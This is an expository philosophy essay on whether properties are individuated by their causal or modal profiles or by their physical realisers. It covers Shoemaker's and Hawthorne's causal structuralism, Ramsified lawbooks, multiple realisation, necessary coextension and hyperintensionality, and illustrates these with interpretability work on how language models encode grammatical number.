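# Individuating properties by their causal and modal profile rather than their physical realiser

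## Properties, causal roles and model features

A property is a way a thing can be, such as being spherical or being negatively charged, and many things can share one. To individuate a property is to say what makes it that property and not another. Some philosophers individuate properties by what they cause, what can cause them, what they require and what they exclude. Others hold that a property has a nature of its own beyond these relations, or that it is the physical state that plays the causal role.

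Negatively charged things repel each other, attract positively charged ones, and have many other effects. Is there anything more to negative charge than the complete list of these effects? A related question arises in research on language models, the neural networks that produce text by predicting the next word. Two models can both track whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and so continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", while storing that fact in quite different numbers, which raises the question of whether they share a property.

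### What makes a property the one it is

Two potatoes that each weigh 300 grams are two instances of one property. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* (1999), which also explains a distinction, due largely to the philosopher David Lewis, between abundant and sparse conceptions of properties. On an abundant conception, there is a property for every meaningful predicate, including "negatively charged or disliked by Socrates". On a sparse conception, there are only the properties responsible for real resemblances between things and for their causal powers, and negative charge is a standard example. Disputes about causal profiles mostly concern sparse properties, since nobody expects being negatively charged or disliked by Socrates to have causal powers of its own.

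Individuation is easy to confuse with identification, which is how people find out which property is present. A chemist can identify an acid by dipping litmus paper in it, but an acid would still be an acid in a world without litmus. A theory of individuation should hold even for properties that nobody could ever detect.

Philosophers usually state such a theory in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough. Being even is necessary for a number to be divisible by four, but not sufficient, since six is even and not divisible by four. Having the same members is both necessary and sufficient for set A and set B to be the same set. The philosopher W. V. Quine wanted a criterion of this sort for every category of thing, and doubted that properties had one. Having the same bearers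 is the obvious candidate, but it is not sufficient. If every creature with a heart also had kidneys, and the reverse, then having a heart and having kidneys would have the same bearers but would plainly still be two properties.

One repair is to consider possible creatures as well as actual ones. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Some possible worlds contain animals with hearts but no kidneys, so the two properties don't always belong to the same animals. "Necessarily" means "in every possible world", and "possibly" means "in at least one". A few philosophers, including Lewis, took other worlds to be as real as ours, but one can talk about possible worlds without believing this.

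For science, though, it may be too strict to require that identical properties have the same bearers in every logically possible world. A physicist might say that for a gas to have a temperature of 300 kelvin is for its molecules to have a mean kinetic energy of 6.21 × 10⁻²¹ joules. These look like two descriptions of one property, yet logic alone does not guarantee that whatever fits one fits the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases have led some philosophers to individuate properties by their causes and effects, or by their place in the laws of nature.

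Causal structuralists and quidditists disagree about whether there is a possible world in which negative charge makes things attract each other. Causal structuralists hold that a property is nothing beyond its causal profile. *What a Structuralist Theory of Properties Could Not Be* presents this as the view that the powers a property confers stay the same across worlds. Structuralists therefore think there is no such world, because a property that made its bearers attract each other would be a different property, even if people called it "negative charge". Quidditists think there is such a world, because negative charge has a quiddity, a nature over and above its profile, and the same property could have had a different role.

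### Roles and realisers

A causal role is a part of a causal profile that somebody picks out. The role of a corkscrew, for example, is to take corks out of bottles. Whatever fills the role in a given system is the role's realiser. Philosophers speak of multiple realisation when different kinds of physical state fill the same role in different systems.

*The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* discusses an example that the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used in 2000 to examine how different two realisers must be to count as two realisations. Shapiro does not count a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design as two, because the difference in metal has no bearing on how they remove corks. He does count a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one as two, because they remove corks in different ways. The waiter's corkscrew levers against the lip of the bottle, while the winged one lifts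 the cork when the user pushes down its two arms. But both drive a screw into the cork and pull, so a stricter judge might call this one mechanism with two kinds of handle. The example doesn't settle how finely to divide up ways of doing a job, which matters a good deal when the systems are brains or networks.

Hilary Putnam brought multiple realisation into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to argue against the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which humans have by means of the hippocampus and bees by means of structures called mushroom bodies. By contrast, all water is H₂O and all H₂O is water. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what it takes for one thing to realise another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes, but they can argue about memory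 or pain without settling that question.

A term for something defined by its function can be ambiguous between a role property and the property that realises it. Biologists define genes by their function of encoding and transmitting genetic information. "Being a gene" could therefore name the role property of having some biochemical property that does this, which creatures with quite different biochemistry could share. It could also name the realiser, the biochemical property that actually does the encoding. Similarly, "what makes this thing able to pull corks" may refer to a corkscrew's having some suitable mechanism, or to its particular arrangement of lever and screw.

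### Numbers, directions and latents

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Pythia-70m, a small model released for research, has six layers and uses lists of 512 numbers. Each layer computes a new list for every token and adds it to the token's existing list. Attention heads, which are components of each layer, copy information from one token's list to another's. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

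Such a list is an activation vector. One can think of it as a point in a 512-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers, and an activation vector can contain more or less of the pattern. If plural subjects move the vector in a certain direction, and later layers raise the probability of "are" when the vector contains a lot of that pattern, then the direction carries grammatical number.

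Researchers look for directions rather than reading off individual entries partly because single entries often respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite an image classifier with a unit that responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. They also give an example of how little the particular numbers may matter. If a network stores "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1), someone could convert it into a network with the same outputs that stores "noun" as (0.5, −3, 2), "singular" as (1.5, 7, 4) and "animal" as (6, −2.5, 1).

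Let h be an activation vector and W the matrix by which the next layer multiplies it. If we store Mh in place of h, for any invertible matrix M, and replace W with WM⁻¹, the next layer computes WM⁻¹Mh = Wh, the same result as before. This works only if the network does nothing except multiply by matrices. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions to each entry separately, and then the cancellation generally fails. Real networks therefore have fewer interchangeable ways to store information than the toy network, though two of them can still do similar work with very different numbers.

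Researchers often look for useful directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to break an activation vector into a few learned directions and then reconstruct it. In one common design, the encoder computes z = TopK(W_e h + b_e). It multiplies the activation vector h by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset, and sets all but the k highest results to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The decoder then adds up one direction per latent, each multiplied by the latent's value, and training reduces the squared distance between this sum and h. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained one set of autoencoders with 8,192 latents for Pythia-70m's 512-entry activation vectors, with only a handful of latents in use at any time.

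People who read latents in this way often find one that responds to a recognisable subject and take it to stand for a feature, something that the model represents and uses. They disagree about what makes two features the same. A good reconstruction also does not show that the model uses the latents. Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders accounted for 80–90% of the variance in Pythia-70m's activations, with one exception, but autoencoders that they trained on a copy of the model with its initial random weights did about as well. Regularities in the text are enough to produce regularities in the activations, even in an untrained network.

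### Taking a latent away

To find out whether a latent matters, one has to intervene on it. Ablation removes the latent's contribution: if latent j has value z_j and direction d_j, the experimenter replaces the activation vector h with h − z_j d_j and runs the rest of the network. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks latents by how much ablating each one worsens a model's predictions on Wikipedia text. Ablation sets the latent to zero, which is not always a natural value, so some experimenters instead substitute an average or the latent's value in a matching sentence.

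Solinsky and Pakhomov mostly did the last of these. They built pairs such as "The dog that the cat sees" and "The dogs that the cat sees", and measured how strongly the model favoured singular verbs over several hundred verb pairs. Then they set one latent on the subject noun to its value in the other sentence. A score of 1 would mean that this change alone shifted the model's verb preference all the way to its level for the other sentence. In Pythia-70m, the strongest plural latent on sentences of this type scored 0.64 for changes from plural to singular and 0.21 for the reverse. In two larger models, the strongest latent scored 0.56 and 0.26 (Gemma-2-2b) and 0.46 and 0.69 (Llama-3.1-8b). These effects are substantial but partial, so no single latent here accounts for all of a model's handling of number. Pythia-70m had several plural latents, including one mainly for people and another mainly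 for inanimate objects.

Experimenters can also ablate other parts of a network, and did so before sparse autoencoders were in use. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that removing fewer than four units reduced long-range plural agreement to chance in each of 20 models. Removing more units made the models mostly produce the singular.

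In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia-1b, and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m with different random seeds, through training. Pythia-1b got subject-verb agreement right on 99.0% of test pairs after 2,000 steps and on 94.8% at the end, after 143,000. Early on, two of its attention heads carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a third head had become the most important. In the finished model, replacing that head's output with its average reduced the gap in log-probability between the right and wrong verb from 3.48 to 1.15, a drop of 67%. Yao and colleagues therefore call the head 67% "necessary". This is a graded measure of how much one network relies on a part, which is looser than a necessary condition in the philosopher's sense. Still, the case looks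 rather like a role passing from one realiser to another while the behaviour stays roughly constant.

### Two questions to keep apart

A causal or modal profile may be able to fix a property, and different realisers may be able to supply the same profile, but neither claim entails the other. They are easy to conflate because someone who cares about what things do, and not what they are made of, will be inclined to accept both.

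A structuralist about charge can deny that it is multiply realised. If negative charge is nothing beyond its causal and modal profile, then anything with that complete profile, in any possible world, has negative charge. It does not follow that several different underlying states can give things negative charge. As far as physicists know, an electron's charge does not depend on a deeper state of the electron that produces the repulsion. If so, charge has no realiser, and therefore is not multiply realised.

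Conversely, a quidditist can agree that waiter's and winged corkscrews realise the same role, because this requires only that different mechanisms do the same job. It is a separate question whether there is anything more to the hardness of the metal, or the charge of its electrons, than what it does. The ability to remove corks is fixed by its role, but only because we defined it by that role, and we cannot infer from that definition whether charge is the same sort of property.

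A property's full causal profile includes everything it contributes to causing and everything that can bring it about, whereas a causal role is a selection from that profile. Steel and aluminium corkscrews have the same role, but the steel one is heavier, and most steels stick to a magnet. Structuralists hold that distinct properties cannot have the same full profile. On their view, distinct realisers can share only part of a profile, and someone has to decide which part counts as the role. Quidditists allow that two distinct properties could have the same full profile.

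The plural latents in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b both respond to plural nouns and promote plural verbs, so described coarsely, they have the same role. They differ on a finer description, because changing the latent was more effective at making sentences singular in Gemma and at making them plural in Llama. Some of this difference may come from the autoencoders, which differed in size, rather than from the models. Even someone who is sure that profiles determine properties would still have to say how much of a profile two networks must share to have the same property.

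## The view that a property is nothing beyond its causal profile

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker published the best-known version of this view in 1980 and revised it in 1998. It starts from the observation that a steel knife can cut wood partly because of its shape and partly because of its material. A steel ball cannot cut wood, and neither can a knife-shaped piece of butter. So the shape contributes to the knife's ability to cut wood, but it does not give that ability to everything that has the shape.

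### Conditional powers

The shape of a knife contributes a conditional power. Shoemaker (1998), in *Causal and Metaphysical Necessity*, explains that a thing has a conditional power if it would have a certain power given certain further properties that are not enough for the power by themselves. For example, a knife-shaped object can cut butter if it is made of wood or steel, so the shape confers a conditional power to cut butter. A knife-shaped object made of steel would also conduct electricity, but so would a steel ball, so the shape does not confer a conditional power to conduct electricity.

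A single property confers a great many conditional powers. Gibb notes in *The Entailment Problem and the Subset Account of Property Realization* that a knife-shaped thing could cut paper if it were made of steel, and could leave a knife-shaped dent in wax if made of wood. A complete list would have to cover every combination of properties that a knife-shaped thing could have, and what the shape adds in each.

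Cross, in *Goodbye, Humean Supervenience*, recounts how Shoemaker stated this view in 1980 in terms of functions. A power is a function that takes circumstances as input and returns effects. For example, when a steel knife is pressed hard against a plank, its power to cut wood returns a cut. A property is a function from sets of other properties to sets of powers. Being knife-shaped returns the power to cut wood, among others, when the input is "made of steel", but far fewer powers when it is "made of butter".

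A property's causal profile includes both its forward-looking features, which concern what it helps to cause, and its backward-looking features, which concern how something can come to have it. For example, one can make steel knife-shaped by grinding down a bar or by pouring molten steel into a mould. Shoemaker came to rely on the backward-looking features because of a difficulty with his first formulation.

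### Why a property is not simply a cluster of powers

Shoemaker's 1980 paper used the slogan "properties are causal powers", but its more careful claim was that a property is a cluster of conditional powers. Shoemaker later withdrew this claim, partly because of a case raised by the philosopher Richard Boyd. Suppose that X is a compound of two substances, Y is a compound of two quite different ones, and the laws of nature guarantee that X and Y behave exactly alike in all circumstances. Being made of X and being made of Y then confer the same conditional powers. If a property were just its cluster of conditional powers, these would be one property, but they seem to be two.

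The two properties seem to differ in their backward-looking features, since different ingredients produce X and Y. But Shoemaker saw that a single property can have several causes, so there may be just one property here that can be produced in two ways. We count two because we think that their different compositions make X and Y different substances, which is an assumption about chemistry rather than about what a property is. Shoemaker therefore conceded that causal features do not individuate properties "without qualification", since non-causal facts can help to settle whether two properties have the same causal features. He also doubted that the case is possible, because X and Y would behave differently if they broke down into their different ingredients. A stricter structuralist could accept that there is one property with two ways of producing it.

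Shoemaker's other reason was that the reduction "is a cheat". Saying what a conditional power is requires mentioning other properties, such as being made of steel, so using conditional powers to explain properties in general is circular.

Whittle (2009) argues in *Causal Nominalism* that the retreat from this view was natural for anyone who takes properties to be basic constituents of the world. If negative charge is an entity in its own right, present in each electron, it is hard to see how it could be nothing but its effects. Whittle explores a way to keep the reduction by giving up the assumption that properties are basic. On this proposal, particular objects are basic instead. For a vase to be fragile is just for it to be true that the vase would break if someone dropped a heavy boulder on it, and so on for a long list of circumstances, without a further entity, fragility, that makes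 this true.

In his 1998 formulation, Shoemaker holds that a property has its causal features essentially, meaning in every possible world where the property exists. He also holds that properties that share all their causal features are identical. Rupert (2008), in *The Causal Theory of Properties and the Causal Theory of Reference*, calls the first claim the essentialist thesis and the second the individuation thesis, and points out that neither entails the other. Two properties could share the same causal profile and each keep it in every world. Conversely, properties might swap profiles from world to world without any two sharing a profile in the same world.

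The essentialist thesis implies that the law that negative charges repel each other could not have been false of negative charge. Most philosophers think that the laws of nature could have been different, but Shoemaker thinks that they are necessary in the strongest sense, just as Saul Kripke had argued that gold is necessarily an element, even though chemists had to discover that it is one. Other possible worlds may still have different laws, because the theory seems to leave room for "alien" properties, which do not occur in our world and could have their own laws, as Shiono (2010) notes in *Shoemaker's Metaphysics of Properties*.

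Kim (2026), in *A New Look at Shoemaker's Theory of Properties*, defends the cluster formulation against one objection, but then presents a counterexample to the idea that properties necessarily go with certain sets of conditional powers, and concludes that the theory is in trouble. Such a counterexample would also damage the 1998 version, because Shoemaker gave up the claim that a property is a cluster of powers but kept the claim that it could not exist without conferring them.

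Gibb thinks that being knife-shaped and made of butter does not confer the conditional power to cut wood if made of steel, since nothing can be made of butter and of steel at once. Shoemaker replied in correspondence that it does, because something with that property could cut wood if it were also made of steel, even though nothing could ever be in a position to use this power. But on the standard account of such conditionals, every conditional with an impossible "if" clause is true, so the butter knife would also have the conditional power to turn wood invisible if it were made of steel. Conditional powers that are this easy to have can hardly be what makes a property the one it is. The objection does not affect ordinary cases such as the steel knife, but anyone who wants to individuate properties by their conditional powers needs a rule for which conditionals count.

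### Hawthorne's definition and its scope

Hawthorne (2001), in *Causal Structuralism*, named the view and stated it more sharply, as the claim that each natural property has a causal profile that is both necessary and sufficient for being that property. Someone who accepts the necessity but not the sufficiency can hold what Hawthorne calls the double aspect view, on which a property could not have had different powers, but two properties with different inner natures could have had the same powers.

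A structuralist could say that only part of the profile is essential. If a property has two causal powers, perhaps only one of them makes it the property it is. Hawthorne sets this option aside because any line between the essential powers and the others would seem arbitrary, and works with the whole profile.

The definition covers only natural properties, those that figure in genuine change and serious causal explanation. It does not cover identity, the relation between a number and its successor, or perhaps the relation of part to whole. It also excludes what philosophers call mere Cambridge properties. For example, a man becomes an uncle when his sister has her first child, even if nothing about him has changed. Being an uncle in this sense is merely relational and does not by itself enable him to do anything.

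Shoemaker similarly restricts his theory to properties that have their causal features non-derivatively. This excludes a property like being "negapos", which a thing has if it is negatively charged and the time is before some future date T, or if it is positively charged and the time is T or later. At present, all negapos things attract positively charged things, but they do so because they are negatively charged, and being negapos contributes nothing further. Shoemaker also says that his account does not apply to properties that make no difference to anything, if there are any. The view therefore explains what individuates properties that have causal profiles, but does not show that every property has one.

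Chakravartty (2003), in *The Dispositional Essentialist View of Properties and Laws*, argues that even if a property is nothing beyond its causal profile, people can recognise it without knowing all the laws in which it figures. He says the opposite view confuses individuation (what makes it that property) with identification (how people recognise it). A researcher can see through a microscope that two samples share a property, provided that some laws connect the samples with the images. The researcher need not know those laws, let alone everything else the property can do.

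### Writing out a profile as a formula

If A's profile mentions B, and B's profile mentions A, a definition of either looks circular. Hawthorne avoids defining them one at a time by borrowing a technique that the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed for scientific terms. Suppose that a very simple world has five properties, A to E. Write "N" for "causally necessitates". The complete lawbook of this world has four laws:

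A N B, A N C, B N D, D N E

N must here mean direct necessitation, or A N D would be a further law. First, join the laws with "and" (∧), and replace each name with a variable, F1 for A, F2 for B and so on:

F1 N F2 ∧ F1 N F3 ∧ F2 N F4 ∧ F4 N F5

Then put a quantifier in front for each variable. "∃F1" means "there is a property F1 such that":

∃F1 ∃F2 ∃F3 ∃F4 ∃F5 (F1 N F2 ∧ F1 N F3 ∧ F2 N F4 ∧ F4 N F5)

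So far, this would also be true of a world with these laws and a hundred others. Since the lawbook is meant to be complete, Hawthorne adds closure clauses inside the brackets, such as:

∀F6 (F4 N F6 → F6 = F5)

In words, whatever F4 necessitates is F5. Similar clauses ensure that F1 necessitates only F2 and F3, that F3 and F5 necessitate nothing, and that nothing necessitates F1. The resulting Ramsified lawbook describes a pattern of causal relations without naming any of the five properties.

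To find out what defines A, delete "∃F1" and leave the rest as it is. F1 now has no quantifier, so the formula is no longer a statement about the world as a whole but a condition that a property may or may not meet:

∃F2 ∃F3 ∃F4 ∃F5 (F1 N F2 ∧ F1 N F3 ∧ F2 N F4 ∧ F4 N F5 ∧ the closure clauses)

A property meets this condition if nothing necessitates it and it necessitates exactly two properties. One of those two must necessitate nothing. The other must necessitate a third property, which necessitates a fourth, which necessitates nothing. Only A meets the condition in the toy world. According to the causal structuralist, any property that meets it, in any possible world, is A.

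Deleting a different quantifier defines a different property. C and E show why the profile must include backward-looking features. Neither necessitates anything, but they differ in what brings them about. C comes directly from a property that nothing necessitates, and E comes at the end of a chain of three steps.

The closure clauses make these definitions very demanding. Suppose another world has the same four laws and one more, by which E necessitates a sixth property. Nothing in that world meets the condition for A, because the chain no longer ends at E. Since every definition includes all the laws, the other four definitions fail too, and none of the five original properties exists there.

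The procedure keeps N's meaning fixed instead of replacing N with a variable, so the structuralist has to treat causal necessitation as basic. The definitions also draw only on the laws, not on the history of the world. For example, the fact that a certain person is tall is no part of what it is to be tall. This restriction to laws matters for Shoemaker's argument about names.

Shoemaker was tempted by a milder version, which he pointed out in reply to Hawthorne's paper. It replaces only the name of the property being defined and keeps the others. A is then the property that necessitates B and C, where "B" and "C" still name particular properties. Suppose the only law in one world is that G necessitates H, and the only law in another is that J necessitates K. The Ramsified lawbooks are identical, so Hawthorne's structuralist thinks these are two descriptions of one possibility. On the milder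 version they are two possibilities, because G necessitates H and J doesn't. The milder version can also handle properties whose roles mirror each other. But Hawthorne interprets it as the view that there are quiddities after all, and that each has a necessary and sufficient condition in its causal relations to the others. On that reading, it gives up the claim that a property is nothing beyond its causal profile.

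### Naming one of two properties that share a role

In 1980 Shoemaker relied heavily on arguments from what we can know about properties, but by 1998 he thought he could do without most of them. He kept an argument about reference. If two properties shared all their causal features, he argued, we could not use a word to refer to one rather than the other, and at best the word would pick out the pair. Neither would then be among the things we call "properties", so he concluded that there are no such properties.

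Hawthorne replies with a case in which someone can name one of the two. Properties P and Q have the same causal profile. A property R produces each of them half the time, and each of them produces S. John has R, and in him R produces P and not Q. John can say, "Let 'Jones' name the property that R just produced in me," and the name refers to P. P caused John to have S and Q did not, but this is a fact about an event in John's life and not part of the laws, so P and Q still have the same profile. They confer exactly the same powers on whatever has them, but they occur in different places.

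Rupert reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that Shoemaker must assume that something counts as a property only if somebody could name it. But a chemical element that formed only after all thinking beings had died out would still be an element. Shoemaker could reply that we could name such an element if we came across it, but it might form only in conditions where nobody could be present.

The argument also assumes that we can name a property only if it affects us in some distinctive way. To challenge this, Rupert imagines two properties with the same causal relations in 1850, one found only in Oregon's Willamette Valley and the other only in Georgia. People in each place coin a word for the property in the things around them. A young Georgian who moves to Oregon and picks up the local word then has a word for each property but can't tell the properties apart. Rupert can fairly assume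 for the sake of argument that there are two properties here, because Shoemaker's argument starts from the same assumption in order to refute it.

Rupert's other way of naming such properties is less convincing. He supposes that one of them would explode in contact with phlogiston, which does not exist, while the other would give off an intense light. Someone could then use that difference to fix the reference of two names. The two properties have the same actual effects, but conditional powers include what a property would do in circumstances that never arise, so a structuralist can reply that the two never had the same profile. The Oregon case does not have this weakness, and together with John's it seems to defeat the argument. Even a successful argument of this kind would have shown only that no two properties in our world share a profile, and Shoemaker thought his claim about other worlds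 was more controversial.

### Whether a property could change its powers

To support the claim about other worlds, Shoemaker compares what could have been with what can change. It seems that he could have been a plumber, which corresponds to the fact that someone just like him could retrain as one. He could not have been a poached egg, and likewise nothing can start out as a human being and end up as an egg. He thinks that limits on how a thing can vary within our world are also limits on how it can vary between worlds. For kinds of stuff, variation within our world includes variation from place to place. Gold cannot have one atomic structure here and another on Mars, so it has the same structure in every world. Similarly, the property of negative charge may be more common in one region than in another, but it cannot obey different laws at different times or places. Shoemaker concludes that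 it obeys the same laws in every world where it exists.

Hawthorne calls the underlying idea the Branch Principle. If a thing could have been a certain way, there is a possible world exactly like the actual one up to some time in which the thing is that way. He thinks this is implausible even for ordinary objects. If determinism is true, the past and the laws leave only one future open, so Hawthorne, who is not a plumber, is not a plumber in any branch. Yet surely he could have been one if the world had been slightly different all along. The same problem arises for a world that consists of two particles that have always existed. Either could apparently have existed alone, but no branch from that world's history contains a particle that was always alone.

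This wording fits what Shoemaker wrote in 1980 about possible histories branching off from the actual one, but his 1998 version is looser. Randy Clarke had pointed out to him that nobody can stop being the child of someone who has visited Paris, although the parent might never have gone. Shoemaker therefore limited the principle to non-historical properties, and asked only whether things of the relevant sort can have such a property and then lose it. Hawthorne's examples may not refute this looser version, because people can take up and give up plumbing even in a deterministic world, and having always been alone looks like a historical property.

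Shoemaker's argument that negative charge cannot change its powers has another weakness. It relies on the claim that laws hold at all times. Someone who believes in quiddities can accept this claim and say it is true because of what we mean by a law. It would not follow that charge is tied to the laws it happens to obey. To the suggestion that the constants of physics might slowly drift, Shoemaker replies that the drift might be in a very stable condition that the strict laws allow to vary, rather than in a strict law. Otherwise he relies on his older arguments about knowledge.

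Rupert objects more directly to the step from our world to others. The laws of nature prevent any human being from living for ten thousand years, but it hardly follows that such a life is impossible in the strongest sense. One can also imagine a body of a given mass affecting the gravitational field slightly differently, then a bit more differently, and so on until mass behaves quite unlike mass as we know it. Shoemaker's reply to appeals of this kind is that people who seem to imagine analysing gold and finding that it is not an element are really imagining analysing something that looks like gold.

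Rupert thinks this borrows too much from Kripke, whose examples come with an explanation of why a necessary truth seems as if it could have been false. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for Venus, and it is easy to see how people who did not know this could have thought that Hesperus might not be Phosphorus. A defender of necessary laws needs a similar explanation of why it seems so obvious that mass could have behaved differently. Shoemaker thinks the burden of proof lies on the other side, because causal necessity is our ordinary model of necessity. Neither can settle the matter just by assigning the burden of proof, but without an independent reason to accept Shoemaker's principle, the argument from change gives little support to the necessity thesis.

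### Whether science needs anything more than the role

Hawthorne thinks the best argument for causal structuralism is its economy. Everything we learn from science about negative charge concerns its causal role. If there were also a quiddity that filled this role, physicists could refer to it only as whatever plays the charge role. Hawthorne asks why philosophers should distinguish a property from its role if no science needs to. Bertrand Russell had already remarked in 1927 that we know the mathematical laws of the physical world but nothing of its intrinsic quality.

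He prefers this argument because it does not depend on doubtful claims about what we can know or name. A believer in quiddities may well be able to refer to charge and know that two electrons share it. The objection is only that science makes no use of quiddities. Unlike the Branch Principle, the argument also needs no general theory of how possibility relates to change. But it supports a weaker conclusion than structuralists want, because causal structuralism is a claim about every possible world. The argument gives a reason not to believe in quiddities without showing that they are impossible.

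Structuralists drop quiddities because science does not need them, but Hawthorne thinks they should be aware that science may not need a rich notion of causation either. Followers of David Hume hold that the world is at bottom a mosaic of local qualities in space and time, and that the laws are just the simplest generalisations about how these qualities are arranged. On that view, the laws depend on the qualities, so the qualities cannot be defined by the laws. A structuralist therefore has to reject the Humean account and treat causal necessitation as a basic feature of the world, though Humeans think science does not need it.

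## The view that a property is fixed by what it necessitates, precludes and makes possible

Some philosophers individuate properties by their modal profiles, which consist of relations such as necessitating or ruling out other properties. These relations differ from causal ones. Being negatively charged makes things repel each other. It also rules out being positively charged overall, but that is not one of its effects. Similarly, a scarlet coat may catch a passer-by's eye, which is part of the causal profile of being scarlet. Being scarlet does not cause the coat to be red, but the coat could not be scarlet without being red.

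### Necessitating, precluding and leaving open

A property P necessitates a property Q if nothing could have P and lack Q. P precludes Q if nothing could have both. Being scarlet necessitates being red and being coloured. It precludes being green and being crimson, if we mean the colour of a thing's whole surface at one time. It is compatible with being square or weighing 300 grams.

On the weak reading of "P makes Q possible", P leaves Q open, meaning that something could have both properties. "Could" here refers to what is metaphysically possible, not to what is possible as far as anyone knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* illustrates the difference with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Someone who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true can say that it may be true and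 may be false, but only one of these is metaphysically possible.

Write □ for "in every possible world", ◇ for "in at least one possible world" and ¬ for "not". The three relations are then:

P necessitates Q: □∀x (Px → Qx)

P precludes Q: □∀x (Px → ¬Qx)

P leaves Q open: ◇∃x (Px ∧ Qx)

If there are negative properties, such as not being green, precluding and making possible can both be defined in terms of necessitating. To preclude being green is to necessitate not being green. P makes Q possible exactly when P does not preclude Q, that is, when P does not necessitate lacking Q. A complete list of what being scarlet necessitates therefore determines what it precludes and makes possible.

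Meyer (2013), in *Modal Property Comprehension*, thinks that, given suitable constraints, we may presumably define new properties from old ones with connectives like "not" and "and". Meyer argues that we may also use "possibly" and "necessarily". On a sparse conception of properties this is too generous. Lemons, sneezes and prime numbers are all non-scarlet, but that does not make them resemble each other. Someone who rejects negative properties for this reason has to list separately what each property precludes.

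On the strong reading, P makes Q possible by enabling something that would otherwise be impossible. This could be defined as the condition that something with P could have Q and nothing without P could, but then being red would enable a thing to be scarlet, which seems wrong because redness does nothing to help. The definition also excludes real cases of enabling, such as a key that enables someone to open a door when a lockpick would have worked as well. Enabling seems to involve an explanation of why something is possible, and the three formulas do not supply one.

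### Why the same profile means the same possible bearers

Suppose P and Q have the same modal profile. P necessitates itself, because in every possible world whatever has P has P. Q necessitates everything P does, so Q necessitates P. By the same reasoning, P necessitates Q. So in every possible world, exactly the same things have P and Q. Philosophers call such properties necessarily coextensive.

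The converse also holds. Suppose that P and Q are necessarily coextensive and that P necessitates R. Anything with Q, in any world, also has P and therefore has R, so Q necessitates R. Similar reasoning shows that P and Q preclude and make possible the same properties. Two properties therefore have the same modal profile if and only if they are necessarily coextensive. The proof does not need negative properties. Adding a list of the properties that necessitate P to its profile would not distinguish it from Q, since all of these necessitate Q too.

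So someone who individuates properties by their modal profiles ends up with necessary coextension, the condition that distinguished having a heart from having kidneys.

The first step of the proof relies on P appearing in its own profile. This is awkward if the profile is meant to explain what P is. The profile of being scarlet is complete only if it includes being scarlet, so it couldn't explain that property to someone who had no idea of it. One could remove a property from its own profile, but then the proof would not work as it stands. The condition is still not circular as a test of whether P and Q are the same property, because necessary coextension concerns only which things have P and Q in which worlds. But it may be circular if worlds are distinguished from one another by which properties things have in them.

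Nearly everyone accepts half of the condition, namely that if P and Q are one property, they have the same modal profile. Opponents of physicalism about the mind use it in modal arguments. If pain is a certain brain state, nothing could have one without the other, so if a creature could be in pain without that brain state, pain is not that state. *Property Identities and Modal Arguments* defends physicalism with counterpart theory, on which what could be true of a thing depends on its counterparts, the things in other worlds that resemble it in relevant ways. Different descriptions can make different resemblances relevant, so "pain" and a neurological term could name one property that seems to necessitate different things under each description. A defender of modal profiles who accepted this would have to say which description of a property gives its real profile.

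### Properties as functions from worlds to bearers

Lewis and Robert Stalnaker defined properties so that necessarily coextensive properties are identical. They treated a property as a function that takes a possible world and returns the set of things that have the property there, called its extension. For example, being scarlet might return a poppy and a letterbox for one world, only the letterbox for another, and nothing for a world without colours. Lewis thought that each thing exists in only one world, so he could take a property to be the set of all actual and possible things that have it.

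The modal relations are then relations between sets. P necessitates Q if P's extension lies inside Q's in every world. P precludes Q if their extensions do not overlap in any world, and leaves Q open if they overlap in at least one. This approach also avoids the circle, because the function is defined without mentioning any property. But it takes for granted which worlds are possible and what is in them. Lewis could do so because he believed other worlds are as real as ours. Stalnaker, who took worlds to be ways things might have been, has more trouble saying what they are without mentioning properties.

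The approach counts being triangular and being trilateral as one property. A figure is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. A closed figure with straight sides always has as many angles as sides, so none could have one property without the other. Yet one property seems to concern angles and the other sides. Being a round square and being a prime number divisible by six are an even more striking case. Nothing in any possible world has either property, so they too would be one property.

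The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls a concept hyperintensional if it distinguishes between necessarily equivalent contents. Belief is hyperintensional because a child who has counted the sides of a figure may believe that it has three sides without believing that it has three angles. The hyperintensional objection to modal profiles is that properties themselves can be distinct even when they are necessarily equivalent.

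Examples about belief do not establish that triangularity and trilaterality are different properties. The child might have two ways of thinking about one property, just as people once had two names for Venus without knowing it. A better case for the objection would be one in which the two properties had different effects regardless of what anyone thought. A machine might feel its way around metal figures, count the corners, and ring a bell when it gets to three. It seems to ring because a figure is triangular, not because it is trilateral. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in a 1982 paper, which Meyer cites, that even logically equivalent predicates may pick out different properties.

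Defenders of the modal view can reply that the machine responds to the individual corners. Corners are different from sides, but it does not follow that having three corners and having three sides are different properties of the whole figure. I think this reply is reasonable, although it means rejecting a natural description of why the bell rang. Lewis was more conciliatory. He thought that people also use "property" in a finer sense, for something with constituents. In that sense, being triangular has a constituent to do with angles that being trilateral lacks.

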